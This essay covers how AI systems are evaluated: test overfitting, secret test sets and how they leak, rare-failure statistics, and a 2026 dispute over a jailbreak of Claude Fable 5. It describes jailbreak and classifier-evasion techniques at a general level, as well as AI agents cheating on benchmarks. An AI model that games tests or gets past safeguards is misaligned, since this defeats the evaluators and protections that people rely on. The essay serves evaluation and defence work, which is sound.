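In practice, people who reuse a test seem to fit their systems to it far less than the mathematics allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, had people label them by the same procedure, and ran old and new classifiers on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test.

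Ten years of fitting to the test does not explain this loss of accuracy. The developers of the newest classifiers had the most opportunity to fit to it, yet their classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder than the original ones, and they could reproduce the original scores almost exactly by using only their easiest photographs.

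So a decade of repeated testing had done little damage, but the classifiers were brittle enough to lose 11 points over a difference the researchers had tried hard to avoid. Keeping some of ImageNet's original photographs secret would not have exposed this weakness, because the classifiers would probably have scored about as well on those as on the public ones.

Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it randomly divides each contest's test data into two parts. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, and their scores on the other part decide the winner. If they have fitted their models to the first part, they should score lower on the second.

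Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked for such drops in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of them in most. Where the best submissions seemed to have fitted the test, the effect was typically less than one percentage point. The exceptions generally had very small tests, one with only 90 items, or had not divided the items at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

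One contest drew 35,247 submissions to a test of 249,344 items, yet the scores on the two parts of the test were almost the same. If one person had made all the submissions, using the majority-vote trick on yes/no questions, the final score could have been about 12 points too high.

Researchers have several explanations for this. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule. Feldman and colleagues show that a test is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers, because random guesses are rarely right and their scores reveal less. ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels, and their best deliberate attack on it gained only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that competing models tend to make the same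 mistakes, so testing another one reveals less than testing an unrelated model.

### Why an authority should be less relaxed

Kaggle's contestants had good reason not to fit their models to the first part of the test, since only the second part decided who won. But a company has an incentive to fit its system to an evaluation authority's test, because it wants a good reported score and there may be no second test. The company may also use AI agents instructed to raise the score, and earlier research on benchmarks found that such agents often cheat when they can.

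Many of an authority's tests would also be small. Ordinary photographs are cheap to collect, but experts have to write sentences in a rare language or questions about biological weapons. On a test with 200 yes/no items, ten submissions could inflate a score by about 7 points. Submissions that differ only slightly, as a company's successive versions often do, would usually inflate it by less.

A secret test can find fewer faults as developers fix the ones it reveals, even when they do so honestly. If an authority reports that a system does badly on names from one language, for example, the developer may collect better data for that language. The system then improves and its next score is higher. But the developer has repaired the faults that the test could detect, so those that remain are increasingly of kinds it doesn't cover. The test can still detect the old fault if a later version brings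 it back, but a high score is no longer much evidence about how the system handles names from other languages.

### The price of protection

NIST, the US standards agency, has run face recognition tests in some form since the 1990s. It tests the same developers for years, running the software they submit on images that it withholds from them. For most of the current tests, a developer may submit once every four months. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the limit saves computing resources and restricts how quickly developers can tune their software to the test data.

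At three submissions a year, a developer would need 33 years to submit the 100 programs in the example. In ten years it could submit 30, enough to inflate a score on 1,000 yes/no items by about 5 points, or a score on 100,000 items by about half a point. A developer could still tune its software in ways the limit doesn't prevent, and the only sure way to detect this would be to compare its scores on the old images with its scores on equally difficult new ones.

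In NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, which tested whether software could recognise people in video, each developer submitted one algorithm, received a report card, and could then submit again in a second phase. This format gives developers some feedback without letting them query the data continually.

The long wait is a serious problem for anyone whose product changes quickly. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with GPT-6 Astra in September, so a four-month limit would have left GPT-6 Astra untested until November. A developer who fixes a fault in a week may also have to wait months to learn whether the fix worked. An authority could exempt repairs to dangerous faults, but companies would then have a reason to describe every update as a repair.

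An evaluation authority can reasonably hide failed items from the developer to keep a general score trustworthy. But hiding an item seems unjustified when a system has given dangerous medical advice and the developer needs the example to understand why. The authority could release and replace that item while keeping the rest of the test secret.

Fresh items are the best protection, because a developer can't have fitted a system to items that did not exist when it was built. But they are expensive, and they make scores harder to compare over time. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, copying the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing classifiers on them. With a pass mark of 75%, at least 30 classifiers would have passed on the original photographs, but none of the same classifiers would have passed on the new ones. An authority that replaces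 its items therefore needs to run some older systems on the new test before it can tell whether a lower score means a worse system or just harder items.

### Who checks the secret questions?

Outsiders cannot see whether a secret test contains wrong answers, unfair questions or images that don't belong. In March 2020, NIST adjusted some of its face recognition results after removing images that should not have been in the test sets, according to a list of changes in a later report (NIST, 2021). To its credit, NIST published the correction, but the developers it affected could not inspect the images themselves.

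There is no reason to think secret tests contain fewer mistakes than public ones such as SWE-bench Verified. But when a test is secret, everyone depends on the evaluator to look for errors and admit them.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) respond to this objection in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* by suggesting that an accreditation body could approve evaluators that meet a certain standard, and that evaluators should be more open when their subject is less sensitive. An authority could also publish its test items once it has stopped using them. Outsiders could then check how good its past tests were, but they would find any mistakes too late to help buyers who had already relied on the scores.

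An evaluator may also want to hide its methods and how it calculates scores. If a developer knows that an evaluator will count only how many harmful requests a filter catches, the developer can get a perfect score by blocking every request. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some cars detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed and other signs, and changed how the emission controls worked outside the tests. Those signs closely matched the published test procedure. So physical products can be easier to fit to a known test than McGregor and Hostetler's crash test example suggests.

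But evaluators who hide their method from a developer also do without its help. After the group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could give evaluators more access and information without seeing the tests, and that the evaluators' independence may be worth the time they spend rediscovering what the developer already knows.

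### Secret questions on the developer's servers

All this assumes that the items stay with the evaluator, which is often not the case when testing a leading commercial model. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in early 2025, in which the evaluator sent questions over the internet to a model running on the company's own computers, so the company could record every question. A single run of a 1,000-item test can therefore expose every item, even though the score reveals very little about any one of them.

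The company would not receive the evaluator's answer key, but its staff or another model could usually work out the right answers. If the test items are attacks on a safeguard, the company can train the model to refuse them without a key. It might also train on the test items unintentionally, by using a collection of user conversations that included them.

Some companies offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what a customer sends. Bucknall and colleagues say it was unclear whether companies used this option for outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that a company had kept its promise. They knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a company had not logged the questions. Contractual penalties would give the company a reason to comply, but the evaluator would still struggle to detect a breach.

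The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, divided their secret items into two sets. They tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set, which they had not published but accepted might leak, and kept a fully private set off OpenAI's servers. This protects the private items, but it also means that the organisers do not use their best-protected test on some of the models that most need testing.

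Running the test somewhere neutral would avoid that compromise. A trusted intermediary could host both the model and the questions, if the company were willing to give up some control. A secure enclave could do much the same while requiring less trust in the host. Google and AVERI piloted this approach, although their pilot did not completely rule out a leak.

Until such arrangements are common, an evaluator can assume that any question it sends to a company's server is no longer secret. It could divide 10,000 items into ten batches and send a company a different batch each time, which would allow ten tests before it had to write more. It could also test each new version on some old items and some new ones of similar difficulty. A much better score on the old items would suggest a leak. To establish that the two sets were equally difficult, the evaluator would have to run them on systems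 that had never seen either. Recht and colleagues' experience with ImageNet suggests that even a careful attempt to match difficulty can be off by 11 points.

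## What it means when evaluators find nothing

Even an evaluator with fresh, secret and well-chosen questions may find no failures. That result is harder to interpret than a successful attack, which proves that a safeguard can fail, because a safeguard that withstands 10,000 attacks may still fail against another.

This asymmetry, which Barnett and Thiergart stress, is absolute only for claims that something never happens. Most of the claims buyers care about are about rates. If a developer claims that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, one failure doesn't refute the claim, and a long run without failures is evidence for it. An evaluator can calculate how strong that evidence is, at least when nobody is trying to make the system fail.

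### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share p of ordinary uses, an evaluator who tests it on n uses picked at random has a (1 − p)^n chance of seeing no failures. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a disaster can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons might otherwise take a complication rate of zero to mean that an operation carries no risk.

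If an AI system passes 3,000 random trials, evaluators can be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Over a million uses, that rate would allow about 1,000 failures. To be 95% confident of no more than one failure per million uses, evaluators would need three million trials without a failure.

The bound applies to the average rate, but people sometimes also treat three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) object to this in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a second run of 3,000 trials would produce three failures on average, but more than three about 35% of the time.

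The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which includes people asking the same thing again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Phi-4's figure rose from 1% to 27%. Testing each request only once would have missed nearly all of this compliance.

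### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A plain pass or fail throws away information. Two requests may both get a refusal, although the model would comply with one of them once in 100 tries and with the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this difference and use it to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain:

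1. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model produces the bad output, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's own word probabilities.
2. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities, since a few of the worst requests often account for much of the risk.
3. They fit a curve to show how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, and extend it to the number expected in real use.

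The curve is a power law in the logarithm of the probability. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing the bad output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. Ten times as many requests have halved the exponent from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will produce the bad output once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. A test that tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have shown no failures.

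Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% would cover true values from 0.1% to 10%, but the rule of three gives no estimate of the worst request at all. The forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time across all test sizes, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

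In most of these experiments, the "bad output" was one particular sentence, because a computer can quickly calculate the probability of a fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller trial that counted any answer containing a key word as bad. In that trial, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The method has limits. A curve based on ten points can move a lot if the test includes one unusual request. The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in requests, while popular models handle billions of requests a day. They also drew the test requests and the requests that stood in for real use from the same source, so they didn't check what happens when people start using a model in new ways.

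Estimating the probabilities can also take many samples. Angell and colleagues cut the number by a factor of 10 to 20 by altering a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, and then correcting for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. But they needed access to the model's internal workings, and even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

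### When somebody is looking for the failure

This arithmetic doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one input in ten million gets past a safeguard. An evaluator who tries 3,000 random inputs has a 0.03% chance of finding one, and there is about a 10% chance that one will appear in a million ordinary uses. An attacker who has found such an input can use it every time and share it with others, so for those people the safeguard's failure rate is 100%.

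The rule of three still gives a valid upper bound on how often random inputs cause failures. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low random failure rate is very weak evidence of how long a skilled search would take. Jones and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their forecasts, which cover only attackers who don't adapt to the model.

An evaluator worried about attackers has to attack the system. If the attacks fail, the number of attempts matters less than how often the evaluator finds weaknesses in systems that have them.

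### How much a clean result should change one's mind

If 800 of 1,000 systems have a certain weakness, an evaluator with a 90% detection rate finds it in 720 of them and misses it in 80. If there are no false alarms, the other 200 systems also pass, so 80 of the 280 clean results, or about 29%, are wrong. With a 50% detection rate, the evaluator would miss the weakness in 400 systems, and about 67% of the 600 clean results would be wrong.

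The next table gives the chance that a system has the weakness after a clean result:

| Share of systems with the weakness | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 20% | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |

You can get these figures quickly by multiplying the odds by the chance of a miss. A share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and a clean result from an evaluator who misses 10% of cases reduces them to 0.4 to 1, or 29%. A second evaluator's clean result reduces the odds again, so clean results from two evaluators who each detect 50% of cases would bring 80% down to 50%. Multiplying twice works only if the evaluators miss cases independently, which evaluators who use the same methods probably don't.

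The starting share matters as much as the detection rate, though people may leave it out because it involves judgement. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that someone who has seen no events should still use everything else they know about the risk, because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when it is used in later decisions.

For jailbreaks, the evidence suggests that the starting share of systems that are not robust is high. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to the end of 2025. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that current safeguards are not robust and that researchers consistently get around them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that had published clean results for two leading models five days before that paper.

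### Why hardly anyone knows the detection rate

A detection rate calculated from past cases will tend to be too high, because some failures that evaluators miss are never discovered. Planting known faults, as researchers have done in a few blind audits, avoids that problem.

If the evaluator finds 12 of 20 faults planted in a system, its estimated detection rate is 60%. If it also finds 9 faults that nobody planted, the system probably had about 15 of those, so about 6 remain undetected.

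Twenty faults is a small sample, though, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. In the example where 80% of systems have the weakness, a clean result would leave a 47% to 71% chance that it is present. Testing with a few hundred planted faults would narrow the range, but building them would be a lot of work.

Planted faults also have to be about as hard to find as natural ones. People can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, and evaluators are probably better at finding those than at finding new kinds. So this method may also overestimate the detection rate, though probably by less than counting past discoveries would.

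### Two tests of Claude Fable 5

In the summer of 2026, two groups published results of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One found no jailbreaks, and the other confirmed 702.

The clean result came from FAR.AI's public leaderboard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks in five domains, four involving weapons and one involving hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 harmful requests (75%). Each attack combined techniques from a set of 67, mostly adapted from public sources. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

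| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

All four models faced the same attacks, so the differences in their results are strong evidence that some companies protect their models much better than others. Expertise also made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, an attack chosen by an expert was about 12 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak as one chosen at random.

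The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, Timm and colleagues could be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations work. An attacker using their tools would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average, which they calculated would cost $14,000. But if 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 attempts, for roughly a tenth of the price. And since there are more than 100 million possible combinations, a rate just below 3 in 1,000 could still leave about 300,000 that work.

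The figure also depends more on how long FAR.AI searched than on how strong a model is. The two weak models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same lower bound for biology because the random search found no universal jailbreaks there either.

FAR.AI could also have missed jailbreaks that it had tried. An automated scorer decided whether each answer was harmful. When team members checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the scorer had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. It had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other answers. Measured detection rates like this are rare, but this one covers only the last step of the search, recognizing a harmful answer once the model has given it.

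The scorer's misses could matter a lot because a jailbreak has to reach a 75% threshold to count as universal. If the errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short. In biology, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The errors can't be perfectly even, because the scorer passed ten biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Timm and colleagues think the errors don't affect how the models compare. That seems likely for Grok and Gemini, but the 200 answers they checked from two well-defended models contained no real jailbreaks, so they could not measure how often the scorer misses one from a model like Fable 5.

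FAR.AI deliberately left a much larger gap by using only static attacks. Adaptive attacks cost too much to run at this scale, even though Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard must therefore miss nearly all jailbreaks that only an adaptive search would find. That may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK's AI Security Institute had repeatedly found them in GPT-5.6.

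FAR.AI allows for this in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard. It asks companies to make sure that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably get dangerous help from a model. Several companies already use defences that stop such attacks, so a company whose model fails has little excuse. A pass means much less, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the clean results as "not a certificate of safety". It seems right to design such a standard so that only a failure supports a firm conclusion. The standard also gives buyers a common measure, which they have lacked. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

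### Why the other group counted 702 failures

The 702 failures come from the first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It counted every harmful reply, whether or not the same attack would have worked on other requests.

| | Timm and colleagues | *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* |
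| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a failure | One attack that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain | One harmful reply to one request |
| Subjects | Weapons and hacking | Ten categories, including hate speech, fraud and medical advice |
| Attacks | Static | Static and adaptive |
| Failures found in Fable 5 | 0 | 702, later revised to 620 |

Each definition makes sense for some purpose. Davies explains that someone would need a universal jailbreak for a harmful project that takes many steps. But for a company whose chatbot talks to teenagers, a single reply that encourages self-harm is a serious failure.

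The two results are also compatible, so reports of "no jailbreaks" and "702 jailbreaks" could both be accurate about the same model. In the revised Italian study, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 5% of requests, far below 75%. The static attacks, the only kind FAR.AI used, succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts. Only 6 of the 620 harmful replies concerned hacking, while 182 were in a category that covers insults, hate speech and discrimination.

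Some of Fable 5's apparent strength comes from not answering. The revised study ran two types of attack on all the models, and Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of those attempts. When it did reply, the strongest attack succeeded 9.7% of the time, almost as often as against the older Opus 4.8. Blocking an attack still means the safeguard worked, but an evaluator who reported only the overall attack success rate would make the model itself look harder to manipulate than it is.

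A good result can also go out of date quickly. Under the same two types of attack, Fable 5 gave a harmful reply in 2.7% of attempts, but its successor, Fable 5.1, did so in 8.2%. One type of attack rewords a request persuasively without learning from refusals, and its success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. The study used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, a buyer would have been wrong to assume that Fable 5.1 was at least as safe as Fable 5.

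The drop from 702 to 620 came from a change of judges. The first version counted a reply as harmful if two out of three AI judges agreed. One of them had voted "harmful" in at least 99% of the cases it saw, so in practice a case needed only one more vote. The revised version required four out of five votes from a new panel. Its members also differed widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro judging 66.5% of the cases harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. For the two types of attack that all the models faced, Fable 5's failure rate would have been 4.5% if one vote had been enough and 0.8% if the vote had to be unanimous. Anthropic points out that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so people have no settled standard to give the judges either.

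## Who decides that a finding counts as a failure: the Claude Fable 5 dispute of 2026

Claude Fable 5 was off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because there was no agreed standard for what counts as a failure. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of its safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the bypass was real but disagreed with the US government about whether it mattered.

### From release to return

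- **June 9:** Anthropic releases two versions of one model. Fable 5 is for the public and has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.
- **June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns senior officials about the bypass.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department puts both versions under export controls, which bar all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic has no quick way to check nationality, so it switches both off for everyone.
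- **June 26:** The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **June 30:** The government lifts the controls.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

Nolan (2026), in the *Fortune* report *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt an AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private groups and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

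### Why the government acted

Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern, so the government's reasons are known mostly from what officials posted online or told reporters. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, according to Sacks, who accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability.

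That last argument is a serious one. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, so an official who hears of a way around them has reason to worry even before anyone knows how serious it is. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having used the bypass, though the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

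Accounts of the final hours conflict. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no leading company could release anything.

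Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government on export controls, read the Amazon report and largely agreed. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used only known flaws and flaws they had planted. She said that people defending software need to use AI in exactly this way and that the government had misread the paper. Techzine also considered the bypass minor "at most" in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew little about the specifics.

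Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results were of little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a task that every model can do cannot show what the strongest one is capable of. A more informative test would be to try the technique on flaws that weaker models miss. If Fable 5 found them, the government's fear would be justified. If the safeguards held, Anthropic would have much better support for calling the bypass narrow. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but none of its three public accounts of the episode describes such a test.

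Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, but it also builds competing models. A ban would hurt Amazon as an investor and distributor but help it as a competitor, so its interests are weak evidence of whether it exaggerated the warning. It may not have volunteered the warning, since Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

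### A safeguard that blocks harmless requests on purpose

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on what it calls the safety margin. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and only those above 70 are dangerous. If it blocks everything above 40, the margin runs from 40 to 70. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 20 points. Requests with a true score of up to 60 now get past the classifier, but they are all harmless. Without the margin, the same disguise would have let through requests with a true score of up to 90, including dangerous ones. A disguise that lowered scores by 40 points would get some dangerous requests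 through even with the margin.

So a bypass can be real without reaching anything dangerous. An evaluator who counts every forbidden answer as a failure will report more failures for a company that widens its safety margin by blocking more harmless requests, even though the wider margin makes the model safer. The company can also change the margin later. Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, so some answers that would have counted as bypasses in June would now be ordinary use.

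The margin also gives a company a convenient defence, because it can say after almost any bypass that the model's answer was harmless anyway. Whether the answer was harmless depends on where the company draws the line. In July, after the dispute, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. Under this list, finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, which puts most of Amazon's results inside the margin. But developing exploits is high-risk and should be blocked, and Amazon's researchers had obtained one exploit. Anthropic regards that exploit as part of routine defensive work, and Moussouris's description of test scripts that someone could develop further sounds fairly mild, but a strict reader of the list could still count the exploit as a failure.

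### What the fix changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop an attacker who adapts.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the change was worthwhile.

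When the classifier blocks a request, it is answered instead by Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison. If that comparison was right, the fix kept very little from attackers and made the product worse for programmers. The fix was much more useful if the technique could have given attackers access to more of the model's abilities.

According to Anthropic, researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so the department's own testers apparently thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a security risk. But this is Anthropic's summary of the centre's opinion, and Anthropic doesn't say which attacks the centre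 tried, how many of them worked, or what result would have kept Fable 5 off the market.

### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic proposed four measures of how serious a jailbreak is, and in July it published a draft scale that combines them into a rating from 0 to 4. These are rough estimates of how Amazon's bypass would have scored:

| Measure | What it covers | Probable score for Amazon's bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
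| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Low, but above zero, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Unclear: the prompting was reportedly simple, but a usable exploit took several stages |
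| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Unclear: Amazon did not publish it, but raised the alarm only two days after release |

The first row would have decided the matter, because under the draft a jailbreak with no capability gain gets an overall rating of 0, or "informational", and receives no further scoring.

The government could have disputed that zero. Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new, but an official might want to score what a more determined attacker could have produced with the technique. The draft also lets people raise a rating, but never lower it, if the formula seems to understate the danger, and it doesn't name who should decide. Even if the two sides had used the same scale, they could have had much the same argument.

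Capability gain also depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour from the same model would score zero today.

This makes sense if the aim is to keep new abilities from attackers, since blocking what they can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. But a company's safeguards can then appear to improve without changing, just because a competitor has released a powerful model with weaker protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question.

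### Fixing the threshold before the test

WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reported during the talks that Fable 5's return would probably depend on Anthropic "fully resolving" the jailbreak concerns. No company could meet that condition if it were taken literally, because Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks. By June 18 the two sides were working on a more definite standard, with common benchmarks for how far a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, what abilities it exposes and what its practical consequences are, according to *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare* compared this to drafting the rulebook "after the whistle".

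"Not robust" has no definite meaning until somebody sets a threshold. FAR.AI later tested Fable 5 only for universal jailbreaks, so Amazon's narrow bypass would not have counted. Franco (2026), who reported the first version of the Italian study, counted single harmful replies and concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable". The government apparently considered any working bypass of such a capable model a failure. If people choose the threshold after seeing a result, the developer will tend to prefer one that makes the finding minor, and a worried official one that makes it serious.

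A threshold for Fable 5 might have relied on 50 software flaws that an evaluator keeps secret and that no widely available model can find. The safeguards would fail if any single technique got Fable 5 to find five of the flaws, or if the safeguards blocked more than 2% of ordinary coding requests. Without the second limit, a company could pass by blocking nearly everything. These numbers are invented, and people could reasonably argue for others. But with numbers agreed in May, Amazon's report would have prompted a test with a definite answer.

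A threshold can't cover every danger, because testers sometimes find kinds of failure nobody had considered. The evaluator should still report these, and a government may need to act on them quickly. The government would then be making a new judgement about risk, and should say so rather than claim that the system failed a test.

### The framework after July

In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models, under which companies give the government access up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential, so outsiders don't know what standards it asks companies to meet. Semafor's *View* objects that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, though it says there is probably not much to hide yet and accepts that some knowledge of how AI could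 be used in cyberattacks should stay private. Hiding the standard is harder to defend than hiding test items, because outsiders who can't see the standard can't check whether the government treats two companies alike.

Researchers who report jailbreaks to AI companies face a similar problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards.

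Anthropic's draft seems to have had some influence. In November the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on four measures that closely match Anthropic's, and compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. It also says that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful and should be handled through ordinary security procedures.

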